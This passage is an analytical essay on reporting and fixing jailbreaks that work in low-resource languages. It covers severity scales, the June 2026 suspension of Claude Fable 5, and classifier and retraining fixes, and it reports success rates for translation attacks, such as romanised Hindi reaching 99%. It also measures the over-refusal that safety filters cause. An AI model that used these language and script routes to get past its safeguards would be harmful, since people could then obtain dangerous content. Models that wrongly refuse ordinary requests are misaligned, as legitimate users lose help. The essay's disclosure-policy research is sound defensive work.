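A benchmark result may or may not be evidence of a flaw. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everybody expects to miss some emails. A report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands of misses may only require updating the training data. A report becomes valuable when it gives an easy way to get past the filter. But they say developers find some outcomes so unacceptable that a single instance is worth reporting. Such outcomes presumably include detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, but not a mildly rude joke in Javanese.

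A working jailbreak is an input, or a short recipe for making inputs, that someone can use today. It shows that the model can fail but not how often. A benchmark measures the failure rate on a set of requests, though it may give an attacker nothing to copy. Developers can test a reported jailbreak by running it. When a report gives a failure rate instead, Cattell and colleagues warn that a vendor may reject a valid report by claiming that the system is performing within its normal limits, and outsiders cannot check that claim.

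CSET lists four ways in which machine-learning weaknesses tend to differ from software bugs, and they apply unevenly to weaknesses in a single language. Patches often fix only part of the problem and make the system perform worse, as with over-refusal. Many systems may remain vulnerable because the vendor cannot or will not patch them; CSET compares them to old Windows XP machines that no longer receive support. Weaknesses can also be specific to each user, because vendors tailor systems and the systems adapt over time. This is less true of a big hosted chat model that serves millions of people, but it applies to products whose deployers have added their own training or filters.

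CSET also argues that working attacks on machine-learning systems are brittle, fail often and serve better as warnings than as threats. Its examples, such as changes in lighting and redundant sensors, come from systems that observe the physical world. In a chat window, a failed attempt takes the attacker only a few seconds, so a translated request that succeeds half the time, as requests in isiZulu did on GPT-4 in 2023, is a practical attack. CSET recommends that disclosures include more working examples, since defenders often cannot confirm a machine-learning weakness any other way. That is good advice for private reports but riskier for public ones, because the examples are likely to work for other readers too.

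### Four findings and what they call for

Suppose a researcher plans to publish a table in which a hosted model gives harmful answers 17 percentage points more often in one language than in English. This benchmark result is reasonable evidence of a flaw if the sample is large enough. With 100 requests per language and rates of 3% and 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 8 to 26 points if the answers are independent. A long embargo would be hard to justify because the table contains no working input and the general pattern is already known, but the developer should get the data and enough notice to check it. The average could still hide a more serious problem. If most of the 17 points come from insults, the gap is a quality problem that the developer ought to fix. If they come from requests about weapons, attackers could use the table to choose what to target, and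 the researcher should hold back at least that part until the developer has had time to respond.

When a published technique also works in a new language, testing it in English helps the finder decide how to disclose the result as well as measure it. If the technique still works in English, the finder has mostly confirmed a known problem. If the developer has stopped it in English but it still works in Yoruba, the fix is incomplete. That finding is new and specific, and the developer can probably act on it, so a private report with a period of silence makes sense even though the technique is public.

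The strongest candidate for coordinated disclosure is a jailbreak that works in only one language but yields usable information about weapons. The developer can start work even if the jailbreak succeeds on only a handful of requests and the finder doesn't know its success rate, because a single instance is unacceptable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk domains. The main doubt is whether the information is usable, which a finder without the relevant expertise can't judge, and trying to find out would mean collecting more of it. The finder should stop at the first answer that seems serious, report it privately and leave the assessment to the developer or a government institute.

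Most of these judgements change for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer can release a better version but cannot recall existing copies, so the weakness may persist for years. Keeping the weakness secret also protects people less, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing in any language and so gains very little from a jailbreak in Yoruba. The people at risk are mainly the users of products built on the model, and the companies behind those products are the ones who can help, by adding a filter or choosing another model.

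Those companies may rely heavily on safeguards they did not build. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI safety company Gray Swan, as saying that a company hosting an open-weight model wants reasonable alignment built in by default. Gray Swan's tests found open-weight models generally more vulnerable to manipulation when they act as agents. The tests were not about languages, but they give deployers a reason to doubt the built-in alignment. Publishing without any notice would still be unkind to deployers, because an attacker could target their public chatbots the same day. A short warning to the larger deployers is worth sending, but waiting for every copy of the model to disappear would mean never publishing.

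When a hosted model and an open-weight version share a weakness, the finder has to account for both. Fixing the hosted service doesn't protect downloaded copies, and publishing the weakness after that fix may expose them.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Severity is repeatedly the deciding question in these cases. In June 2026, a leading model was offline for almost three weeks because of a disagreement about how severe one jailbreak was. The jailbreak concerned cybersecurity, not low-resource languages, but it is relevant here because it was narrow, as many language weaknesses are, and because nobody had an agreed scale for judging it.

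Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to CNAS, no government had used such powers to restrict an AI model before.

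In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details and that the evidence so far was verbal. It described the finding as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. CNAS quotes the administration as attributing the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", and says the directive came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

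Anthropic's fuller account on 30 June adds that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reports that all of them could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work. That description is generous, because the list of uses Anthropic later published for Fable 5's classifiers puts exploit development among the high-risk activities they should block. The comparison is a better argument for low severity, but Anthropic ran it itself and had an interest in getting its product back on the market.

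The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained the new classifier. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their reported agreement supports Anthropic's view of the safeguards as a whole, but it does not settle how serious Amazon's finding was. Technical evidence might not have settled that question either. During the suspension, the software developer Simon Willison quoted a news report in which an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might be an "attitude fix". This is weak evidence because the source is anonymous and the account is second-hand.

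SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Someone who reports a weakness in Yoruba can expect similar objections. They could answer several of them in advance by including results for the same requests in English and on one or two other models.

### Breadth, capability and ease of use

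Severity depends first on how many kinds of harmful request the jailbreak unlocks. Anthropic distinguishes three levels. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers only for requests that are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them.

Organizations define a universal jailbreak differently. FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one risk domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. CNAS uses the word for added text that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Translation into isiZulu worked on 53% of harmful requests to GPT-4 in 2023, too few to exceed FAR.AI's threshold. Trying four languages in turn worked on 79%, which would just have exceeded it, assuming similar rates within each domain.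 A report that uses the word "universal" should therefore give the threshold and the types of request.

Capability gained is the difference between what the jailbroken model provides and what an attacker could already get elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Jailbreaking a model into finding Log4Shell just before then would have given an attacker something no other tool could. Doing so today would add nothing, because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

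Ease of use covers the skill and effort an attacker needs. Plain translation is about as easy as an attack can be. An attack that requires a fluent speaker to hold a long conversation in isiXhosa takes more work, and far fewer attackers could manage it.

In July 2026 Anthropic combined these criteria in an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization (the effort needed to turn the technique into a working attack) and discoverability (how easily an attacker can obtain it). The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0. Otherwise assessors may raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include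 a single very dangerous output, even from a narrow or unreliable technique, and the lack of a near-term mitigation.

None of the draft's four axes refers to human language, and the accompanying text mentions only programming languages. Someone could still use the axes to score a language weakness. Discoverability and ease of weaponization would both be high, because the basic technique is public and needs only a translation tool. Breadth would be high if refusals failed across the board in that language. The overall rating would then depend almost entirely on capability gain. The draft's allowance for problems without a near-term mitigation could also matter, since *The Language Barrier* found that safety training in low-resource languages brought little improvement.

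A public technique gets the full score for discoverability, while one that needs months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero. These scores fairly reflect the current risk, but they also mean that keeping a finding confidential lowers its total. A developer that sets its priorities by the total may therefore respond later to a careful finder who keeps the details private than to someone who posts everything online.

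The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released a similar scheme in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0 of this Jailbreak Rating Framework, which scores each jailbreak from zero to three on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A jailbreak scores three for scope if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Like Anthropic's draft, the framework covers only cybersecurity and has no score for language.

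A finder with a jailbreak that yields information on chemical weapons would need a different scale. 0DIN, an AI security group, has one that covers drugs, chemical and biological threats and several other kinds of content, as Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, explains. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × average fidelity)

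Fidelity measures how much of the prohibited content the model produces. A jailbreak in one language that works on all three test subjects with 80% fidelity scores 6.05 if it affects one model out of ten, from one vendor out of five, and 9.4 if it affects every model from every vendor. Testing the language on other companies' models can therefore raise the score by more than three points. The formula doesn't account for what an attacker could find elsewhere, so instructions available in any library could score as high as new ones.

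### CNAS's proposals

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS published proposals for the US government to judge jailbreaks on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks means how dangerous the content is and whether people could get it anyway, and diffusion means how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Depth, the distinctive criterion, is whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or when the model acts as an agent over many steps.

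| Scheme | What assessors score | Harms covered | Allows for what attackers can get elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft CJS | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Cyber | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery | Cyber | Yes |
| CNAS | Universality, depth, unlocks, diffusion | Any | Yes |
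| 0DIN | Vendors, models and subjects affected; fidelity | Drugs, chemical, biological and others | No |

Reporting the conversation length is particularly useful for language-specific weaknesses, because Marx and Dunaiski found a contrast between single requests and longer conversations. A report that a model is "unsafe in isiZulu" could refer to either, and the developer would need to look in different places for each.

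CNAS also proposes a permanent process under CAISI and the National Security Agency. It would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, assess the severity and authorise public disclosure. The government's response would match the assessment, ranging from a patch for that jailbreak, to wider corrections or identity checks, to cutting off public access. CNAS does not mention languages, but translations are obvious variants to test, and a central body could test them on many more models than most finders could.

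Authorising disclosure is the most contentious part. It would give a government a say over publication, which finders and vendors have traditionally settled between themselves. Many of the people best able to find a weakness in isiXhosa or Bengali live outside the United States, and some may hesitate to report through a process that an American intelligence agency helps to run. They may accept government involvement in return for expert assessment of a jailbreak that yields weapons information, but requiring official permission to publish a table of refusal rates in Bengali would be out of proportion to the risk.

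All of these scales rate jailbreaks mainly by what they give an attacker. A model that gives a distressed Swahili speaker harmful advice about self-harm has supplied no cyber capability, so Anthropic's draft would rate the weakness CJS-0 if anyone scored it. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that a zero on its scale means the developer should handle the jailbreak under its ordinary policies, not that the jailbreak is harmless. A finder who reports such a weakness will need to argue its severity on other grounds, such as how many people use the model in Swahili and what they ask it for.

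## What it takes to fix a weakness in one language

Fixing a weakness in isiXhosa can mean three different things. The developer can block the reported prompt, which may take an hour and stops only people who copy that prompt. It can block the technique in isiXhosa, so that other requests made the same way also fail. Or it can improve safety across languages, so that the technique also fails in Sesotho, for example.

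In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) retrained an input classifier to block several jailbreak techniques, using one successful example of each. When they trained it only on those examples, repeated many times, new attacks using the same techniques or altered versions of them still succeeded 12% of the time. Adding 1,000 machine-written variations per technique reduced the rate to about 1.3%. A developer that has only blocked the reported prompt has therefore probably not fixed the weakness.

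### Safety training in the language

The most direct way to make a model safer in a language is to fine-tune it on refusals in that language, along with helpful answers to harmless requests on related topics. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced a safety benchmark in ten languages, called for this kind of work in languages other than English.

Translated data can supply much of this if someone checks it. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 translated samples, filtered for quality, did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. *MPO* (2025) uses the model's best language, usually English, as a guide for the others. For each request, the researchers measure how strongly the model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. This margin, called the reward gap, was much smaller in lower-resource languages on the three small open models they examined. Training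 then pushes the gap in each language towards the gap in the best one.

Some of these efforts make models less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a team that trained open models to imitate the refusals of a stronger OpenAI model. Without filtering, this raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 percentage points, because the models learned poorly from ambiguous refusals in borderline cases. Another team found that fine-tuning a model on a new language can weaken its safety even if all the new data is harmless. A company that fine-tunes a model on Hausa should therefore repeat its safety tests in the model's other languages too.

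Safety training is also slow. The developer has to find people to write and review the data, then train the model and retest it in every language, because fine-tuning can change its behaviour in any of them. This probably takes months if the developer has no staff who speak the language. The training may achieve little if the model barely knows the language, as *The Language Barrier* found, and it misses any local harm that nobody thought to include in the data.

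Researchers have tried to avoid most of this work by editing the model's internals. One method in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues finds the small set of weights responsible for much of the safety behaviour and adjusts it with a single calculation. Another copies safety-related layers from a safer model. Both lowered unsafe rates while largely preserving general ability. The weight-editing team tested only Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, so the method may not work as well on a large commercial model. It could still interest companies that build on open-weight models and cannot wait for the original developer's fix.

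### What safety training costs ordinary speakers

Safety training can make a model less useful, and the loss varies by language. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models with copies that had the refusal mechanism removed. They used harmless requests that sound dangerous, translated into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and had another model judge which answer was more helpful. Their measure, the safety cost, is the share of comparisons that the copy without refusals wins. If that copy won 45% of comparisons in English and 55% in Korean, the safety cost would be 10 percentage points higher in Korean.

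Both versions have the same command of Korean, so this design largely separates the effect of safety training from the model's general weakness in the language. The models lost more usefulness in most of the other languages than in English, and in many they also gained less protection, which Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. In Chinese, the models gained nearly as much protection as in English, but most still lost more usefulness. Qwen3 lost little usefulness in some languages, but only because its safeguards often failed to engage there.

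Refusals explain only part of the loss. On the hardest set of requests, the loss closely followed the refusal rate. On the other two sets, the difference in refusals was close to zero in most cases, yet the judge still preferred the copy without refusals, mainly because its answers were more practical and covered more ground. A developer that checks a fix only by counting refusals would miss this. The study is limited because one model judged the answers, another translated, and none of the five languages is as poorly resourced as isiXhosa or Yoruba. Yoon and colleagues also suggest that Llama 3.3's official support for Thai helped reduce the loss, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the loss in Thai was slightly higher.

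### Classifiers that read the language, and classifiers that read a translation

A developer can change a classifier without retraining the model or altering its answers to requests the classifier allows, so classifiers are the usual quick fix. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 took about two weeks, though it addressed a cybersecurity jailbreak rather than a language-specific one.

Estimates of how much data a multilingual classifier needs vary widely. Lemofouet and colleagues describe CultureGuard, whose developers used language models to write 386,000 culturally adapted samples in nine languages and native speakers to check them. The classifier also worked in some languages it had not been trained on. The developers of ConsistentGuard used only 1,000 samples, trained their classifier to reason before deciding, and reported better results than larger classifiers. If 1,000 samples are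 enough elsewhere, a developer could collect the data for one language in a few weeks. However, both teams tested their own classifiers, and a classifier that does well on a benchmark may still fail on Hindi typed in Latin letters, as many people type it on their phones.

The alternative is to translate each message into English and run the English classifier on the translation. A developer that already has both tools could set this up in days. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which this approach beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. That result is compatible with the Singapore team's finding that naively translated data made a classifier worse, because the Singapore team translated training examples out of English rather than users' messages into it.

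Translation should work particularly well against an attacker who relies on a translation tool. If the tool can turn an English request into isiZulu clear enough for the model to answer, it can probably turn the isiZulu back into English clear enough to classify. A fluent speaker who uses slang or mixes languages is harder to catch. The 2025 study was also about toxic language, whereas a request for weapons instructions can be polite. Lemofouet and colleagues report that some harms change meaning in translation, and an English classifier may not recognise the name of a dangerous local product even when the translation is correct.

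Ordinary speakers of the language wait longer for an answer if the system translates every message first. Bad translations also cause the system to block harmless messages, for example when a word for a farm chemical is translated as "poison".

### How many harmless requests a classifier blocks

A classifier that sounds accurate can still be wrong about nearly everyone it stops. Suppose a new Hausa classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 3% of harmless ones, and that people send the model 100,000 requests in Hausa each day. All these numbers are illustrative. The outcome depends on how many of the requests are harmful:

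| Harmful share | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless blocked per harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 100 | 2,970 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 2,997 | 33 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1 | 3,000 | 333 |

If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful and a filter wrongly blocks about 3% of the harmless ones, about 97% of the requests it blocks are harmless. If 10,000 people send ten requests a day each and the mistakes fall at random, about 2,600 people get at least one wrong refusal every day. In practice the mistakes would cluster on certain subjects, so fewer people would be affected, but a nurse who asks about drug doses might be refused constantly.

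The developer could reduce wrong refusals by sending only the blocked requests to a slower, more careful check. If the first check wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, and the second releases 90% of those but still blocks 95% of the harmful ones it receives, wrong refusals would fall from about 3,000 to 300 a day. The system would still stop about 85 of the 100 harmful requests. This assumes the two checks make different mistakes, which is less likely if both rely on the same poor translation.

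*Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and treats the rise as an important step backwards. A 3% rate of wrong refusals in Hausa would be 13 times as high but would barely change the overall average. If Hausa made up one request in a thousand, the new classifier would add only 0.003 percentage points to the developer's total refusal rate. To notice wrong refusals in Hausa, the developer has to measure them separately.

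### Monitoring accounts and changing the instructions

Account monitoring can detect an account that sends the same dangerous request in one language after another, and the developer can then warn the user or close the account. Monitoring does not prevent the first harmful answer, but a developer can add a rule like this within a day or so, which makes it a useful stopgap while preparing a classifier.

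Lemofouet and colleagues point out that switching between languages is normal in many African settings, so a rule that treats switching as suspicious would also flag a good many ordinary users. Monitoring is of little use against an attacker who needs only one answer, and it does not cover downloaded models. It also does not protect people who get a dangerous reply to an innocent question.

A person or program also has to understand conversations in the language. hilaryan's *One Model, Many Personalities* describes how Anthropic compared the values Claude expresses across 309,815 anonymised conversations, with roughly 5,000 for each combination of three models and 20 languages. Although the project did not examine safety, it shows that a developer can study its live traffic by language. It covered only the 20 most common languages on the platform, and a safety check with the same cut-off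 would leave out most low-resource languages.

Developers can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In its July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than without them. An instruction to apply the same rules in every language would take minutes to add, but it would protect only people who use the developer's own app. Other companies reach the model through its programming interface, without the app's instructions, so a bank that builds an isiZulu assistant on it would have to add the instruction itself.

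### Replacing the model

A new model can improve safety in many languages at once, because it comes with new training text, new safety training, and often new classifiers. It is also the slowest fix, and the developer may have finalized most of the training data long before a report arrives.

A new model can get worse in one area while its overall figures look fine. Claude Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful single requests, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all of the difference came from questions about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in a set of coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. Neither result is about a particular language, but the same could happen in one,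 so a developer that fixed a weakness in isiXhosa in the old model needs to test isiXhosa again in the new one. Deployers may also stay on the old model for months, so their users get the replacement later or not at all.

### The dispute over speed

Google does not think a disclosure programme is the right answer to jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who quote this in their August 2026 article for AI Frontiers, reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

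Their description matches the research by Peng and colleagues, to which both men have some connection. Barton-Cooper works for MATS, the research programme in which the project began, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose staff helped with the computing. The team made an altered version of each of six known attack techniques, to imitate attackers who adapt once a defence is in place. They placed an input classifier, Llama Guard 2, in front of three chat models and tried five ways of updating the defence from a few successful attacks.

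Retraining the classifier worked best. For each example, another language model wrote many new attacks in the same style, and the team trained the classifier on these and ordinary requests. With one example per technique, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on the altered versions. The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests, though the researchers note that the classifier had partly adapted to the set of requests they used for that test.

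This is good evidence that a developer can close some techniques quickly, but the team did not report results by language. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, which is in English. Two of the six techniques included translation, but only as one of several ways to disguise words, alongside misspellings and random characters. The paper mentions low-resource languages only when it lists other attacks that have had some success.

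The method could fail at several points in isiXhosa. The model that writes the variations has to produce natural isiXhosa, and even in the original tests some of its attempts did not follow the example properly. The classifier has to learn from text in a language it has hardly seen, and the developer needs a supply of ordinary isiXhosa requests so that the classifier does not learn to block the language itself. The researchers also assume that someone can detect successful jailbreaks after they happen, which is much harder if both the staff and the automated judge are weak in isiXhosa.

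Since the benchmark is open source, someone could test this with fairly little work. They could give the classifier one successful isiXhosa attack, generate variations with and without a native speaker's help, and measure the effect on new attacks in isiXhosa, in the related isiZulu and in an unrelated language such as Hmong. If the attacks succeeded less often in all three languages, Google's objection would look much weaker for language-specific jailbreaks.

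Google and its critics are partly talking about different kinds of fix. Google is right that making a model equally safe in every language takes a long time and needs people with different skills. But a developer can still block one reported technique in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Peng and colleagues would not rely on a quick response alone where a single answer could cause great harm. For a jailbreak that yields weapons information, the developer needs stronger safeguards in place before anyone reports it. For most other weaknesses, it seems reasonable for a finder to ask for a partial fix within weeks, though it is not yet clear how well one would work in isiXhosa.

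### Retesting a fix in the language

A retest should use new requests, because the developer may have trained on the ones in the report. It should also use enough requests to detect rare failures. If a developer sends 100 new isiXhosa requests and gets no harmful answers, the true unsafe rate could still be as high as 3%, which might be acceptable for requests for insults but not for requests about nerve agents.

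The way people write a language also matters. Ifebi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-8B complied with 15% of harmful requests in plain Hindi, 48% after the text was run back and forth through a translation tool, and 99% when the Hindi was in Latin letters. Their scoring probably inflates these figures, but a developer that tested only plain Hindi would still have badly underestimated the problem. In Yoruba, changing the script had the opposite effect on two other models, reducing the attack success rate to zero. A developer may therefore learn very little about one script from a fix that works in another.

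Counting refusals also misses some unsafe answers. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that a model may agree with a dangerous belief in the user's question, such as that a toxic plant is a safe remedy, even when the user hasn't asked for anything forbidden. A native speaker should therefore read at least a sample of the answers from before and after the change.

When retesting, the developer should send the same requests in English and in one or two neighbouring languages, along with harmless requests in each language. If the unsafe rate in isiXhosa falls from 40% to 5% but refusals of harmless requests rise from 1% to 20%, the model has mostly learned to refuse requests in isiXhosa. If the reported weakness appeared only in long conversations, the retest has to use long conversations too.

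### What developers publish about safety by language

Developers usually publish test results for a new model in a system card. Outsiders can rarely use these cards to check whether a weakness in a particular language has gone away.

Anthropic reported in its August 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* that it had tested single harmful requests only in English, as part of a shortened evaluation. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, the tests covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and Anthropic found minimal differences between them. This is useful evidence for those seven languages, but none of them is among the low-resource languages in MultiJail, and a result in Hindi doesn't show how a model would respond in Hausa. To interpret even the seven results, readers would also want to know whether native speakers wrote the requests or Anthropic translated them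 from English.

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported for the first time how much less accurate the model's answers are in several low-resource languages than in English. In a card from early 2026, Anthropic listed two multilingual knowledge tests under capabilities, in a different chapter from the tests on harmful requests. It would make sense to run both kinds of test in the same languages. As a model gets better at Yoruba, its harmful answers in Yoruba also become more useful, so an improvement in accuracy is a good reason to repeat the safety test.

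Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models and found that the developers of only five reported any work on multilingual safety. In the academic research they reviewed, even widely spoken languages other than English received little attention, and researchers rarely studied one of them on its own. Many papers that covered only English did not say so. A developer that wants to fix a weakness in one language may therefore find few earlier studies of that language. Yong and colleagues argue that the field needs linguists and anthropologists as well as machine-learning researchers.

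One recommendation is to report the worst result across languages as well as the average. If a model has an unsafe rate of 1% in nine languages and 40% in a tenth, its average is 4.9%, which makes a severe problem in one language look like a mild problem in all of them. Another recommendation is that developers warn users whose language has had no safety testing. A warning would be easy to add and would help users while they wait for a fix, which may take months.

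### Whether disclosure led to the fixes

The leading commercial models refuse far more plainly translated requests than GPT-4 did in 2023. Researchers' reports may have prompted this improvement, but it could also have happened without them. Developers trained newer models on more text in more languages, which Lee and colleagues favour as the explanation. They also strengthened refusal training in general and added classifiers. These changes all happened over the same three years, so the before-and-after figures cannot separate their effects.

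The 2023 studies may well have helped by drawing attention to the problem. But developers could read both without receiving a private report, so any influence the studies had would be better evidence for the value of publication than for that of coordinated disclosure. The MultiJail test has also been public since 2023. If developers trained on its requests or close copies, newer models would do better on it than on fresh requests, and their scores would overstate the improvement.

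A developer could provide much better evidence from its own records. For each report, it would need to publish when the report arrived, the language and general type of request, what kind of change it made and when, and the unsafe rate before and after on requests it had kept out of training. It would also need to publish rates for languages nobody had reported. Suppose the rate in isiXhosa falls from 40% to 10% after a report, while the rate in Sesotho, which nobody reported, falls from 38% to 12% over the same period. IsiXhosa improved by 30 points and Sesotho by 26, so the report may account for only about 4 points. The true effect could be larger if the work on isiXhosa also helped Sesotho, a related language, so the developer should include an unrelated language as well.

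Timing would help too. If the unsafe rate in isiXhosa dropped the week the developer installed a new isiXhosa classifier, while the model stayed the same, the classifier would be the obvious explanation. An internal record showing that the report prompted the work would connect the disclosure to the fix. In its account of Fable 5, Anthropic comes fairly close to this by naming the report, the new classifier and the result, but few reports about isiXhosa will come with the same government pressure.

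Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent body publish how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks. Those figures would be more useful if broken down by language, because a developer that fixes English weaknesses in ten days and Hausa ones in ten months could otherwise report an acceptable average. Publishing these figures would not require the developer to release a working prompt.

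## Where a finding can be reported

Many AI companies give outsiders no way to report a weakness, such as a jailbreak in isiZulu. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for reporting policies at 264 companies. They found no channel at 96 (36%), not even an email address for security problems. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The paper also gives an acceptance rate of 27% for jailbreaks, which is easy to misread.

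### What the 27% is a share of

Piao and colleagues took their companies from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes in nine AI categories. To find each company's policy, they searched bug bounty platforms, the web, the company's own site and security.txt files, which state how to report a security problem. They may have missed some channels, but they point out that a researcher with something to report would probably have missed them too.

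This gave them 168 policies, and they recorded each type of AI problem that a policy explicitly accepted or excluded. Jailbreaking came up 11 times, with 3 acceptances (27%) and 8 exclusions. The 27% is a share of those 11 mentions, so it doesn't imply that about 71 of all 264 companies accept jailbreaks. If one company changed its policy, the figure would move to 18% or 36%.

Most policies do not mention jailbreaks, so the finder has to guess whether they are covered. The policy for the coding tool Cursor does not mention AI vulnerabilities, but the company has fixed some, including one that let an attacker run code through the tool's AI agent.

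The finder's choice of words may matter too. Policies accepted "harmful output" in 10 of 22 mentions, a higher rate than for jailbreaking. A plain question in Hausa that gets dangerous advice fits either description, so the finder may do better to describe the harmful answer first. The most common reasons for rejecting AI reports were that the report showed no real impact, that the model was behaving as expected, and that the company could not reproduce the problem. A finder can address the last objection by keeping good records.

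Companies that train models were easier to reach, and only 8% had no reporting channel. But Gartner's lists leave out most of the smaller companies that put a ready-made model into a website chatbot. Piao and colleagues' preliminary impression is that these companies have not yet adopted policies on AI vulnerabilities. A clinic whose assistant gives bad advice in isiZulu would probably be one of these companies. The survey also ends in August 2025, and the leading developers have since changed their programmes.

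### OpenAI

OpenAI has separate programmes for security bugs, safety problems and biological risks, but a jailbreak that works only in isiZulu does not clearly belong in any of them.

OpenAI (2026) opened its public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers problems such as hijacked AI agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways to evade an account ban. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. Dangerous self-harm advice in isiZulu would satisfy the first condition. The second is harder to show, because an outsider cannot see whether the developer could fix the problem with a classifier or would need to retrain the model. OpenAI also rules out jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine, so a report should explain the harm early.

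The biology programme pays much better and has much stricter requirements. According to OpenAI (2026), it became a permanent private programme in July and pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biosafety tests. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The previous round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required a single prompt that got answers to all five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation.

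A prompt in isiZulu could in principle pass such a test. But if it worked on each question 53% of the time, the rate the Brown researchers measured for isiZulu on GPT-4, and the results were independent, it would succeed on all five only about 4% of the time. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes, but the test is a poor way to catch a serious weakness that works about half the time.

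For most language weaknesses, that leaves the form OpenAI offers ordinary users for reporting content that breaks its policies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared this form with 11 other reporting systems and found no process for sharing the form's reports with other affected organisations and no path to public disclosure.

OpenAI changed its security programme again in November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that typical rewards for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled. The increase applies to vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software, so it offers little to someone who finds that ChatGPT gives dangerous advice in isiZulu.

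### Anthropic

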